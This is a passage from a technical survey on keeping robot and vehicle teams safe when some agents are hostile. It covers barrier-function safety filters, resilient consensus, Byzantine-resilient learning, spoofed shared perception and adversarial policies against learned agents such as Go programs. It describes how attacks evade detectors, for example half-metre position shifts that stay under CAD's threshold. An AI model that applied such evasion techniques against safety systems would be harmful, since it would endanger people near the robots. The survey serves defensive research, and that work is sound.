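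Usevitch's 2026 paper extends the theory to matrix barrier functions but reports no experiments. It replaces the single number h with a symmetric matrix H, and a state is safe when none of H's eigenvalues is negative. This can express rules such as "at least three of these five conditions must hold". The smallest eigenvalue of dH/dt + αH must be at least δ.

The adversarial part of this extension has a gap because Usevitch defines the adversary's action as the one that minimises its contribution to dH/dt, and a set of matrices does not always have a minimum. If B is between A and C and drives towards A, one margin shrinks and the other grows, so no single action is worst for the whole matrix. Requiring the condition to hold for every extreme action of the adversary could close the gap, since that also covers all the actions in between, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the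 number of adversaries.

### Recognising an attacker by its motion

All of these adversarial conditions require the normal agents to already know which agents are hostile. Mustafa and Panagou, in *Adversary Detection and Resilient Control for Multi-Agent Systems*, try to infer this from motion. Their method calculates a critical zone, the furthest that two agents' relative position could change over a short window if the normal agent did all it could to stay safe and the other did all it could to collide with it. An agent comes under suspicion when its distance to a neighbour is less than the required distance plus the critical zone. Two honest robots may come this close in a narrow aisle, so the method flags an agent only if it also fails to get closer to its assigned goal throughout the window.

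Once an agent is flagged, the filter assumes it will take the worst action and uses the observed motion of all the others. In a simulation with three robots, one abandoned its task after 800 seconds and chased another. The method flagged it at 907 seconds. The chaser hit its target at 1,116 seconds without countermeasures, but never hit it when they were used.

The goal test suits a team whose members have known destinations. A can't use it on another company's robot, because A doesn't know that robot's goal. The test can also wrongly flag an honest robot that backs away from its goal to get around a pallet, and it can miss an attacker whose victim is between the attacker and the attacker's goal.

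Another weakness of the safety proof is that the quadratic program always has a solution, but only because it can choose a new α at every step. Against the adversary with a top speed of 1.2 metres per second, A in full reverse satisfies the condition with α = 2 when h is 10 centimetres, and with α = 20 when h is 1 centimetre. The program therefore still has solutions as the margin shrinks to zero. Mustafa and Panagou rule out this case by assuming that a safe action exists at the edge of the safe set and that adversaries have the same limits on their actions as normal agents.

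Their second test is for adversaries that lead a formation astray without colliding with other robots. It marks a robot as a suspect when its spacing is wrong with respect to more than half of its neighbours, which works only if at most half of those neighbours are adversarial. In a simulation with six robots, two drew the formation away from its goal. The other four reached the goal once they ignored the positions of those two.

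### Agents that nobody on the team controls

Many agents outside a team's control are just heading to their own destinations. *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies teams in which each robot sees only some of these agents. Every controlled robot estimates the states of all the others from its own observations and its neighbours' estimates, then uses them to calculate the barrier function h. Because the estimates can be wrong, the robot subtracts a correction that adapts over time and keeps the calculated value strictly below the true one. The true h is therefore positive as long as the calculated value stays at zero or above.

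The method needs a connected communication network, at least one controlled robot that observes each stranger, and a safe starting state. Every robot must also have the current value of h, for example by measuring distance directly. The strangers' actions must have bounded effects, but the team doesn't have to know the bound.

The theorem places no limit on how hard a controlled robot can act in response, so it doesn't show that A could escape from an agent faster than itself. In the only simulation, three controlled robots and one uncontrolled robot drove among three obstacles, and one controlled robot had to stay within 1.25 metres of the uncontrolled one. The robots satisfied every constraint. But the uncontrolled robot had the same speed limit as the others and headed for its own goal, so the test provides little evidence about safety under attack.

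### Measuring danger in seconds

Distance alone is a poor measure of danger for aircraft because it doesn't account for whether they are flying apart or how fast they are closing. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) uses the adversarial time-to-collision τ, the shortest time in which another agent could reach the aircraft if the aircraft kept its present velocity and the other agent pursued it as hard as its own speed and acceleration limits allowed. The barrier is h = τ − τ_c, where τ_c is the time the aircraft needs to react.

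For the two warehouse robots, let τ be the time until they are 2 metres apart. If B pursues A at 0.8 metres per second and the margin is 1 metre, τ is 1/1.8 = 0.56 seconds when A drives towards B at 1 metre per second, 1.25 seconds when A stands still, and 3.3 seconds when A retreats at 0.5 metres per second. To keep τ at 1 second or more, A may approach B at no more than 0.2 metres per second, which is the same limit the distance barrier gave with α = 1.

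For vehicles that control only their acceleration, a distance barrier needs the high-order version of the barrier condition. The ordinary condition is enough for the time barrier because it depends on the aircraft's velocity as well as its position. The time barrier steers the aircraft away from the point where the pursuer would intercept it.

Finding the exact time takes a lot of computation, so the practical version makes two simplifications that weaken the guarantee. It assumes that the pursuer follows a particular steering rule, so the guarantee covers only pursuers that do. It also uses a neural network to estimate the resulting time, and if the network overestimates it, even this narrower guarantee no longer applies. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues suggest training a network that never overestimates, which would restore the guarantee against pursuers that follow the rule.

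In long three-dimensional simulations of pursuit and formation flight, the aircraft made up to twice as much progress between waypoints as with a high-order distance barrier, at half the collision rate. The pursuers could fly at up to 0.75 kilometres per second. The method therefore reduces the risk from fast pursuers but doesn't eliminate it.

### Solving the whole pursuit

A pursuit-evasion game covers the whole encounter, not just one moment as a barrier condition does. The evader tries to maximize the smallest margin between the two agents, and the pursuer tries to minimize it. Rufus Isaacs developed the mathematics of such games, and in 2005 Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin published a method, now called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, for computing the states from which the evader can avoid a collision.

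Let V(x, T) be the largest margin that A can guarantee throughout the next T seconds, starting from state x, whatever B does. With no time left to play, V is simply h. For longer games it follows the equation

∂V/∂T = min{0, max min ∇V·F(x, u_A, u_B)},

where F gives the rate of change of the joint state, A chooses u_A for the maximum and B chooses u_B for the minimum. The outer minimum with zero prevents A from making up for an earlier violation by getting away later. A can stay safe for T seconds exactly when V(x, T) is zero or more.

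For the two robots on an open line, the equation can be solved by hand. If B's top speed is 1.2 metres per second and A reverses at 1, the inner part is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so V = h − 0.2T. With h = 1, A can stay safe for five seconds, as calculated earlier. If B's top speed is 0.8, the inner part is positive and V = h for every T, so A can stay safe indefinitely. If A could change its speed instantly, it could even drive at full speed until almost no margin was left and then reverse. The barrier with α = 1 forbids this safe manoeuvre because it restricts A long before A has to reverse.

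A computer normally solves the equation on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. At 100 points per variable, the relative position and heading of two robots require a million points. Adding both robots' speeds makes it ten billion. A second pursuer adds a position, a heading and a speed, bringing the total to 10¹⁸. This is why Choi and colleagues computed their barrier and conflict range in advance for one pair of aircraft at a time. Barthel Sorensen and colleagues leave the aircraft's own evasive response out of τ so that they can compute τ pair by pair. Pairwise solutions do not cover pursuers that cooperate, though. For example, two slow robots can trap a fast one that neither could catch alone.

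### Treating every stranger as hostile

A robot that can't tell friend from enemy could assume the worst of everyone. The cost shows up even when the stranger is a worker who stands still. To pass this person, A must stay far enough away that the barrier condition would hold if they suddenly rushed at it, which means at least 2 + v/α metres, where v is their assumed top speed. With α = 1 and no allowance for the interval between decisions, the limits are:

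| Assumed top speed of the stranger | A's speed limit towards the stranger at 3 m | Closest distance for passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 2.0 m |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 2.8 m |
| 1.2 m/s | retreat at 0.2 m/s | 3.2 m |
| 1.5 m/s | retreat at 0.5 m/s | 3.5 m |

If A assumes that a standing worker has a top speed of 1.2 metres per second, it cannot pass the worker in an aisle where it can get no more than 3 metres away. The problem is worse with two strangers. If one stands 2.7 metres ahead of A and the other 2.7 metres behind, and A assumes a top speed of 0.8 metres per second for both, it has to retreat from both at once, so the filter has no solution even though nobody has moved.

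A larger α reduces the distance. With α = 4 and an assumed speed of 0.8, A is allowed to pass at 2.2 metres. But the allowance for a 0.05-second interval also quadruples, to 0.36 metres per second, which raises the distance to 2.29 metres. A also reacts later and so has to react harder, which a robot with weak brakes may be unable to do.

Detection can reduce how much the worst-case assumption slows normal robots. Mustafa and Panagou apply that assumption only to flagged agents and add a smaller buffer for the rest, so an attacker faces a weaker defence until it is flagged. Their method flagged the attacker 209 seconds before the collision, but an attack across a 3-metre gap at 1.2 metres per second would leave less than three seconds. Neither they nor Usevitch and Panagou measured how much the worst-case assumption slows normal robots, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

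Detection seems worth its risks when teammates have known goals and approach from far away. At a crossing where strangers appear a few metres away, A has little time to judge them, so a speed limiter on every visiting vehicle would do more to let A pass than a better detector would.

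## Agreeing and learning when some messages are false

An agent can cause a collision just by sending false messages. Robots use messages to agree on shared numbers, to learn from each other's experience and to find out about people they can't see. The main defences compare several messages about the same thing and differ in how many honest senders they need.

### Agreement by averaging

Suppose that five robots need a common estimate of how many seconds a truck takes to get from the warehouse gate to the crossing. Robot i starts with its own estimate xᵢ. In every round it replaces this with a weighted average of its own value and those of its neighbours, which are the robots it can exchange messages with:

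xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

The weights wᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. If every robot follows the rule and the network is connected, all the estimates converge to one value. Control theorists call this consensus.

*Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (Wehbe and Williams, 2022) points out that a single robot can drive the others to any value by never changing its own. Suppose that five robots are agreeing on how many seconds they have to clear the crossing. Four honest robots start with the correct value, 10, and the fifth always sends 100. With equal weights, the honest robots move to 28 after one round, 42.4 after two and just over 90 after ten.

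### Dropping the extremes

The standard defence is the W-MSR algorithm (short for Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced). The designer chooses F, the largest number of liars to allow for. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, set out the steps that each normal robot takes in every round:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. Of the values larger than its own, it drops the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
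3. Of the values smaller than its own, it drops the F smallest, or again all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It takes a weighted average of its own value and whatever is left.

With F = 1, a robot that holds 10 and receives 9, 11, 12 and 100 drops 9 and 100. It then averages 10, 11 and 12 with equal weights and moves to 11. Averaging all five values equally would move it to 28.4.

A false value can survive the trimming only if it lies within the range of honest values. If a liar's value is above the robot's own and survives, the robot has dropped F values at least as large. There are at most F − 1 other liars, so at least one dropped value came from an honest neighbour. Since every surviving value lies within the range of honest values, the new average does too. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) states that, in a suitable network, the normal agents therefore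 converge to a common value within the range of their starting values, whatever the liars do.

The common value can differ from the average of the honest values. In the example, the four honest values average 10.5, but the robot moved to 11 because it dropped an honest 9 along with the false 100. If the honest estimates range from 5 to 40 seconds, a guarantee that the common value will fall between them is of little use.

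### How many links the team needs

Trimming can also discard honest values that the robots need to reach agreement. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a network of two equal groups, in which every robot is linked to everyone in its own group and to exactly one robot in the other. With ten robots, an attacker would have to remove five to split this network. But if one group starts with the value 10 and the other with 20, every robot receives only one value that differs from its own, treats it as extreme and drops it. The robots therefore never change their values, and the groups never agree, even though every robot is honest.

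To rule out such stalemates, a network must be r-robust for a large enough r. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with r or more neighbours outside its group. The network of ten is only 1-robust. W-MSR works if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and no normal robot has more than F liars among its neighbours. The robustness requirement cannot be lowered to 2F in general because, according to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022), for every F above zero there is a 2F-robust network in which the algorithm fails.

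Five fully connected robots meet the condition for one liar. Of any two non-overlapping groups, the smaller has at most two members, and each of them has at least three neighbours outside the group. The network is therefore 3-robust, which is the 2F + 1 required when F = 1. Four fully connected robots are only 2-robust, because when they are split into two pairs, each robot has only two neighbours outside its pair. A network of n fully connected robots is n/2-robust, rounded up, and no network of n robots is more robust. Meeting the condition for F liars therefore takes at least 4F + 1 robots, or nine for two liars.

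The three robots at the crossing fall short of this, but they may still cope with one liar if it has to send everyone the same value. Suppose A holds 10, B holds 20 and C is the liar. Whatever single number C sends, at least one of A and B moves towards the other. If C can send different values, it can send 5 to A and 25 to B. A then receives one smaller and one larger value, drops both and stays at 10. B stays at 20 for the same reason, so C can keep them apart forever.

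*r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives the condition for W-MSR to succeed against liars that send all their neighbours the same value. With at most F liars in the whole network, W-MSR succeeds if and only if the network is (F + 1, F + 1)-robust. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups, either every robot in one of the groups has at least r neighbours outside that group, or at least s robots across the two groups have at least r neighbours outside their own group. Three fully connected robots meet this condition for F = 1. A radio channel on which everyone hears the same broadcast therefore improves security, because it stops a liar from sending different values to different neighbours.

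Zhang, Fata and Sundaram prove that deciding whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more, so no known algorithm can check every large network quickly. They also show that the check is easier for robots spread along a single line, each linked to those within range. In that layout, robustness equals connectivity, the number of robots an attacker must remove to split the network.

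### Keeping the network while the robots move

Robots can usually communicate only with others within radio range, so a team can lose its robustness just by moving. A control barrier function can prevent this by limiting how fast the robots lose the links they need.

*Maintaining Strong r-Robustness in Reconfigurable Multi-Robot Networks using Control Barrier Functions* (Lee and Panagou, 2024) considers teams in which leaders send out a reference value, such as a speed limit, that followers have to adopt. The network must be strongly r-robust with respect to the leaders, which means that every group of followers contains a robot with at least r neighbours outside the group. If r = 2F + 1 at all times and no normal robot has more than F neighbours that send false messages, the normal followers converge to the leaders' value.

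Strong r-robustness is easier to check. The procedure starts with only the leaders marked as active, then repeatedly activates any follower with at least r active neighbours. The network is strongly r-robust exactly when every follower ends up active. For example, suppose r = 3 and there are four leaders. Follower A is linked to three leaders, and follower B is linked to two leaders and to A. A becomes active first, and then B does. If A drives out of range of one of its leaders, neither follower has three active neighbours, so neither can become active and the network is no longer strongly 3-robust.

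A barrier function has to change smoothly, so a link that suddenly disappears is a problem. Lee and Panagou give each link a strength that fades to zero at the edge of radio range, and replace each yes-or-no activation with a smooth value that never exceeds it. If the smoothed process activates every follower, the real one does too. With this barrier, the robots can swap neighbours as they move, but computing it requires the positions of the whole team, and some robots may report false ones.

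Their 2025 condition needs only a count. If every normal robot always has at least

F + n/2 neighbours (with n/2 rounded down),

then W-MSR succeeds against up to F liars in the whole team, as long as each liar sends the same value to all its neighbours. With eleven robots and two liars, the threshold is 2 + 5 = 7. Each robot can count its own neighbours, and its barrier function is roughly the sum of its link strengths minus 7. It also needs to know how well connected its neighbours are, so that it doesn't leave one of them short, and here a liar can interfere.

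Lee and Panagou simulated eleven robots with a radio range of 3 metres and commanded them to move in four different directions. Two adversarial robots sent random values and, in some runs, misreported their connectivity. The robots spread out until the normal ones were close to losing their seventh neighbour, then stopped, and the normal robots reached agreement in every run. When the adversarial robots understated their connectivity, the others moved closer to them. When they overstated it, the team spread further and one adversarial robot fell below seven neighbours, but the normal robots still reached agreement. The proof assumes that adversarial robots follow the controller's movement commands and misstate their connectivity by a constant amount, so it doesn't cover a robot that drives away.

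In the simulation, each of the eleven robots must stay within 3 metres of seven others, so they can't serve a whole warehouse. Wehbe and Williams let the robots separate to explore and bring them together from time to time at the places where they are most likely to have a robust network. Even with a robust network, W-MSR applies only to values that all robots have in common, and robots that measure different spots have no common values to compare. Wehbe and Williams therefore apply it to two parameters that describe how measurements vary across the whole area, which every robot can estimate, and leave out the individual measurements.

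### Learning from one another's estimates

The same difficulty affects learning. Suppose each robot observes only its own reward, while the team wants the policy with the highest average reward. To judge a policy, the robots must estimate that average together. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if even one robot may be Byzantine, no algorithm can always give the honest robots the exact average of their own rewards. This holds even when every robot can talk to every other, and when the Byzantine robot follows the policy and lies only in its messages.

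The proof uses four robots that earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 at every step. Suppose the first is Byzantine but follows the algorithm exactly. The honest average is then (2 + 3 + 4)/3 = 3. If the fourth is Byzantine instead and also follows the algorithm exactly, the honest average is (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2. The second and third robots receive the same messages in both cases, so they must arrive at the same answer, which is wrong in at least one case. Comparing messages cannot distinguish an honest robot with an unusual reward from one that is lying.

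Hairi and colleagues then weaken the goal to a weighted average of the honest rewards. Even then, no algorithm can guarantee nonzero weight for more than N − f honest robots, where N is the number of honest robots and f the largest number of Byzantine ones. In a team of ten with two Byzantine members, the rewards of two honest robots may get zero weight. That matters for safety if one of those two works in the aisle with the most near misses.

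Their own algorithm drops the f largest and f smallest estimates and averages the rest. In a simulation with ten agents, two of them malicious, it did better overall than five other ways of combining estimates. The evidence is thin, though, because the proof covers only estimates with a single adjustable parameter, while the simulation used 40 features to describe each situation and had the agents move at random throughout. The proof also shows only that the honest agents agree, and the value they agree on may keep drifting.

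An exact answer is possible if the robots are all honest and only the links between them are under attack. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, build on an earlier method in which each robot i keeps an estimate Qᵢ(x, u) of the long-run team cost of taking joint action u in state x. After each step, it updates

Qᵢ(x, u) ← Qᵢ(x, u) − β Σⱼ (Qᵢ(x, u) − Qⱼ(x, u)) + α (cᵢ + γ minᵥ Qᵢ(x′, v) − Qᵢ(x, u)).

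Here cᵢ is the robot's own cost, x′ is the next state, v ranges over the possible next actions, and α and β are step sizes that shrink over time. The β term pulls the estimate towards the neighbours' estimates, and the α term towards the robot's own experience. Without attacks, all estimates converge to the optimum. Trimming extreme values prevents exact convergence, because A may accept B's estimate while B discards A's. The pulls between them then no longer balance, so the team settles only near the optimum.

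Lee and Panagou filter out false values by counting identical copies. Each robot sends its estimate to its neighbours, which pass it on, so most estimates arrive by several routes. A robot accepts a value only if it receives at least 3F + 1 identical copies, where F is now the number of links that an attacker can corrupt in each round. A corrupted link can mislead the robots at both ends, so after the first round up to 2F robots may pass on a false value. In the second round the attacker can insert F more false copies, for a total of at most 3F, which is one too few for a robot to accept the value.

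If two robots are connected by 6F + 1 separate routes of at most two links each, the attack can spoil 3F of them, which leaves the 3F + 1 copies needed for a true value to get through. The theorem requires every pair of robots to have either at least 6F + 1 such routes or none, and the pairs that have them must together link the whole team. For F = 1, one suitable design has a core of seven robots all linked to each other, with every other robot linked to all seven. Unlike r-robustness, this condition can be checked quickly, in time that grows with the cube of the number of robots.

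In the simulation, ten robots had to learn which pair to assign to each of six tasks, while an attacker corrupted one random link in every round. The robots found the best pair for all six tasks, whereas a method that trims extreme values got four wrong. Their method requires a lot of communication, since a robot with nine neighbours may have to relay 81 numbers per update. Every robot must also observe the full state and the joint action, which robots can't do when shelves block their view. The theorem doesn't cover even a single compromised robot, because such a robot can send the same false message along all its links.

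### False data in shared perception

In shared perception, robots pass on what they see, so robot C can tell robot A about the worker whom the shelves hide from A. Vehicles may exchange raw sensor data, lists of detected objects or, most often, feature maps, which are grids of numbers that a neural network computes from the sensor data. Each vehicle fuses the maps it receives with its own and detects objects in the result. *CP-uniGuard* (2025) describes two attacks, one in which an attacker alters a map in transit and another in which a malicious vehicle with a valid identity sends a false map. Digital signatures can stop only the first.

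False data can add a nonexistent object, or erase or move a real one. The vehicle brakes for a nonexistent pedestrian and may run over an erased one. Most defences look for large disagreements of this kind. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, describe an attack that keeps the disagreement small. It makes a real car appear up to half a metre from its true place in each frame (an update of the shared picture, made ten to twenty times a second). The tracking software mistakes the shifts for motion and predicts that the car will change lanes.

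A rough calculation shows why this goes unnoticed. CAD, one of the tested defences, compares the vehicles' maps of free and occupied space and reacts when the conflicting area exceeds about 2.7 square metres. An invented car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide exceeds that threshold because it covers 7.2 square metres, but making a real car of that length appear half a metre to one side adds only 2 square metres. Defences that compare whole feature maps do no better because the attack changes only about 50 of 140,000 grid positions.

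In closed-loop simulation, the attack made a car brake on a clear road in 9 of 12 cases and lose about half its speed within a second. When the attack made a stopped vehicle appear to be out of the way, the car braked dangerously late in 4 of 10 cases. On recorded data, the false prediction brought the other vehicle within 3 metres in 19% to 50% of simulated cases, but in only 7% to 11% of real-world ones.

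Zhang, Zhang and Mao also propose a defence, PoseGuard, which compares the vehicles' feature maps only around objects that matter for the next driving decision. The table shows the share of attacks each defence detects when set to raise false alarms in 5% of normal cases, so a detection rate near 5% is no better than chance.

| Defence | Shifts of 0.5–2 m, simulated | Shifts of 0.5–2 m, real data | Shifts up to 0.5 m per frame, simulated | Shifts up to 0.5 m per frame, real data |
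|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 47–73% | 22% | 5–13% | 6–7% |
| LUCIA (trust scores from whole feature maps) | 7–10% | 7% | 5–9% | 4% |
| MADE (compares results with and without each vehicle) | 8–9% | 7% | 7–8% | 6% |
| PoseGuard | 96–99% | 81% | 58–84% | 49–53% |

PoseGuard takes less than 5 milliseconds per frame on a server with a powerful graphics card. It is clearly the best of the four, but relying on it alone would be a mistake. It detected a less forceful version of the attack in only 9% to 15% of cases, and that version still moved the car as intended in 42% to 68%. False alarms are also a problem, because if the 5% rate applied to each frame separately, a vehicle that processes ten frames a second would have one every two seconds on average.

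*All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu et al., 2026) drops the assumption that a vehicle can rely on its own sensors, since an attacker may deceive those as well. Its method, PRBI, uses the last reliable frame as a reference. Normally, about 80% of the distinct objects detected across two consecutive frames appear in both. Under the attacks studied, this share rarely exceeded 30%. When it drops, PRBI splits the vehicles into two groups, fuses each group's data separately and checks which result still matches the reference. It then regroups the vehicles in the next frame. A vehicle whose groups never match the reference is probably malicious.

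With five vehicles, PRBI needed an average of 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 7.1 for ROBOSAC and 6.7 for PASAC, two earlier methods that test samples of vehicles. PRBI identified every malicious vehicle, and it wrongly flagged honest ones only when two of the five were malicious, at a rate of 6%. With no defence, one attack cut detection precision from 80.7 to 17.0 (out of 100), far below the 56.4 scored by a vehicle that ignored all shared data. PRBI restored precision to 68.9, which is moderately better than not sharing.

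The estimate of the number of attackers took longer to settle in larger teams. It settled within about four frames for five vehicles, but took about 100 frames for 15 and up to 500 for 20, which is 50 seconds at ten frames a second. Until the estimate settles, PRBI leaves out the vehicles it flags as possible attackers.

A more serious weakness is that the similarity measure may miss small changes. If the last frame showed ten objects and an attacker erases one, nine of ten still match, so the similarity is 90%, higher than in normal traffic, even if the erased object is the worker. Yu and colleagues tested attacks that wreck the whole picture, but PRBI would probably miss one that removes a single person or moves a single car by half a metre. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, mentions a more adaptive approach that learns how consistently each pair of vehicles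 observes the same things and gives less weight to those that disagree. This approach also depends on overlapping views.

For hidden agents, the views often don't overlap. Zhang, Zhang and Mao argue that attacks in a vehicle's blind spots are hard to detect but do little damage, because the affected objects tend to be far away. In their example, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim. That may be true of roads, but in a warehouse, shelves create blind spots much closer to the robot.

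### Messages that robots learn to send

Some teams learn what to tell each other during training. Their messages are lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, so robot A can't check one against its camera as it could check "aisle 4 is empty". Robot A can still limit how much any one message affects its action. A defence is certified if its designers can prove such a limit for every possible change to a given number of messages.

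The ablated message ensemble, a certified method that Sun, Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2022, runs the policy on small subsets of the messages instead of all of them at once. Suppose that A receives six messages, of which one may be false. It runs its policy on each of the 15 possible pairs of messages and drives at the median of the 15 recommended speeds. A false message would appear in five pairs, so the other ten recommendations would rest on true messages alone. Because these ten are a majority, the median can't be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest.

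For a choice such as "go" or "brake", A can take a vote. If "brake" wins by 13 to 2 when all messages are true, an attacker who controls one message can change at most five votes, so "brake" still wins by at least 8 to 7. With two false messages, only six of the 15 pairs are clean, and the guarantee for the median fails. Using single messages instead of pairs would restore the guarantee, because four of six recommendations would be clean, but each would rest on less information. A must also run the policy 15 times per decision, or run it on a random sample of the pairs, which makes the guarantee probabilistic.

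The certificate limits the attacker's influence but doesn't make the action safe. Suppose only C sees the worker, and it sends a true warning. The warning appears in only five of the 15 pairs, and if the other ten recommend full speed, A drives on. A lone honest witness is mathematically indistinguishable from a lone liar, as in the proof by Hairi and colleagues.

A robot can avoid this problem by treating warnings and all-clears differently, at least where messages have a fixed meaning. One warning is enough to make A slow down, but A shrinks the hidden region in its safety filter only if F + 1 robots that can see the spot all send an all-clear. If at most F robots lie, at least one of those senders is honest. As long as the honest robots' sensors are correct, false messages can then delay the team but can't make A treat an occupied spot as empty. One liar can still cause considerable delay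 by sending constant warnings. And where only C can see round the corner, its all-clear doesn't count, so A must approach as slowly as if C had sent nothing.

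## Learning a team policy when an unknown member works against the team

Suppose that robots A, B and C push a heavy load across the warehouse, each with a force of 100 newtons. If B secretly pushes the other way, the total force drops from 300 newtons to 100, even though every message the robots exchanged was true. A robot can discard its neighbours' most extreme reports before averaging the rest, but filtering messages doesn't help when the harm comes from an action, because the other robots can't remove B's push from the total force. The loyal robots can only choose their own actions to reduce the effect of B's, usually without knowing which robot is compromised.

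### Adversarial policies

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) showed how much harm an agent can do through its actions alone, using games between two simulated humanoid robots. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. The researchers froze each victim's policy and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps. A frozen victim is part of the environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker must be able to play against the victim but doesn't need access to the victim's network.

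In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up, because seeing it lie in a contorted position made the runner fall over. When the researchers fed the runner a fixed, typical position for its opponent instead of the true one, the runner won 99% of the time. Unfamiliarity alone did not cause the failure, since a blocker that went limp or moved at random won less than 1% of games.

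Training the runner further against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first had originally, this time by tripping the runner.

Later work found the same pattern in much stronger systems. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries that won more than 97% of games against KataGo, a Go program, at a superhuman setting. Amateur players can beat these adversaries. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

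- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to the program's training. The program then never lost to the original adversary, but further training raised that adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%.
- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training the program for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing budget, still won 81% of games at one superhuman setting.
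- They also built a Go program on a different type of neural network, and it lost to the same general kind of attack.

Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should be a favourable case for defence, because the rules are fixed and an attacker has few legal moves. Teams have the further difficulty that a member working against them can limit how well even a robust policy performs. For example, if B can park in the only aisle, no policy of A's will get the delivery through.

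### Training against attackers

In adversarial training, an attacker controls some of the team's actions during training so that the other members learn to cope. A simple attacker gives agent i the action

ãᵢ = argmin Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where the minimum is over agent i's possible actions aᵢ, a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions and Q is the critic's estimate of the team's future reward from state s. A cap on the number of attacked steps keeps the task possible. Once the attacker's rule is fixed, its effect is the same as a change in how the environment responds, so the team can train with the usual algorithms.

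Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that attacks on one agent at a time are too easy to defend against, because the other agents can help it. Their Wolfpack attack therefore also targets the helpers. It changes one randomly chosen agent's action for a single step, then estimates how much each other agent would change its behaviour in response. Over the next few steps, typically three, it takes over the agents that would change most. A second network predicts how the game will develop and picks the moments when an attack would do the most damage. In the warehouse, the attacker might stop B in the middle of the crossing and then take control of the robots that turn round to make room.

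Lee and colleagues use the name WALL for training against this attack. They tested it on six scenarios from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, in which a team of video-game units, each with a limited view, fights an enemy team. They compared it with other methods, including ROMANCE (2023), which trains a team against a varied population of attackers that each target one agent at a time. The table shows average win rates.

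| Attackers during training | No attack | Random attack | Varied single-agent attackers | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (QMIX, a standard method) | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| Varied single-agent attackers (ROMANCE) | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Wolfpack (WALL) | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

WALL did best in every column and lost no performance when there was no attack. ROMANCE held up well against the kind of attacker it had trained with, but against Wolfpack it did slightly worse than a policy trained with random attacks. Its training attackers varied, but they all targeted single agents, which did not prepare the team for a coordinated attack.

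A year later, WALL turned out to have the same weakness. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed an attack that disrupts the links between team members. It measures these links by mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The attack randomly splits the team into two groups at the start of each game and blanks out the parts of an agent's observations that reveal most about the other group. At some steps it also changes the smaller group's actions to ones as unrelated as possible to the other group's actions. WALL's win rate dropped sharply under this attack.

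The group's new training method, IBAL, uses the interaction-breaking attack. It did better than the earlier methods against both old and new attacks, and also when one or two members were missing from the start. With one of eight units missing, its team won 88.4% of games. When the researchers kept the same targets in training but distorted the observations slightly instead of blanking them out, its win rate fell to 38.5%. On another map the drop was smaller, from 88.7% to 77.6%. So the way an attacker disrupts the same targets can affect what the team learns.

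Training against the strongest possible attacker doesn't solve this. In both StarCraft studies, the team learned less when the attacker controlled too many members at once, because the team then rarely cooperated successfully.

Training against an attacker that adapts seems to help. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), some of the six agents try to profit from the others' cooperation without contributing. Each team's score measures how well the best free-rider found after training does against it, and values near 1 mean that the free-rider gains little. Teams trained against a free-rider with a fixed strategy scored 1.8 to 2.2, while teams trained against free-riders that kept learning scored about 1.2 to 1.5. Using one learning free-rider, a population of four or a larger league made little difference. The study is about fair sharing rather than safety, and all its free-riders had the same goal.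 Its findings are still consistent with ROMANCE's if adding more attackers of one kind does little to prepare a team for another kind.

### Keeping a belief about each partner

Adversarial training can also make a team too suspicious. Suppose 10% of the robots A meets are hostile, and only hostile ones fail to yield. A's reward for driving on is 1 if the other robot yields and −10 if it doesn't, and its reward for waiting is 0. The expected reward for driving on is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so A does best to wait for every robot, including the 90% that would have yielded.

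A can do better by watching B first. Suppose that a hostile robot creeps over the stop line with probability 0.6, and a loyal one with probability 0.1. If B creeps over the line, Bayes' rule gives

P(hostile | move) = (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%.
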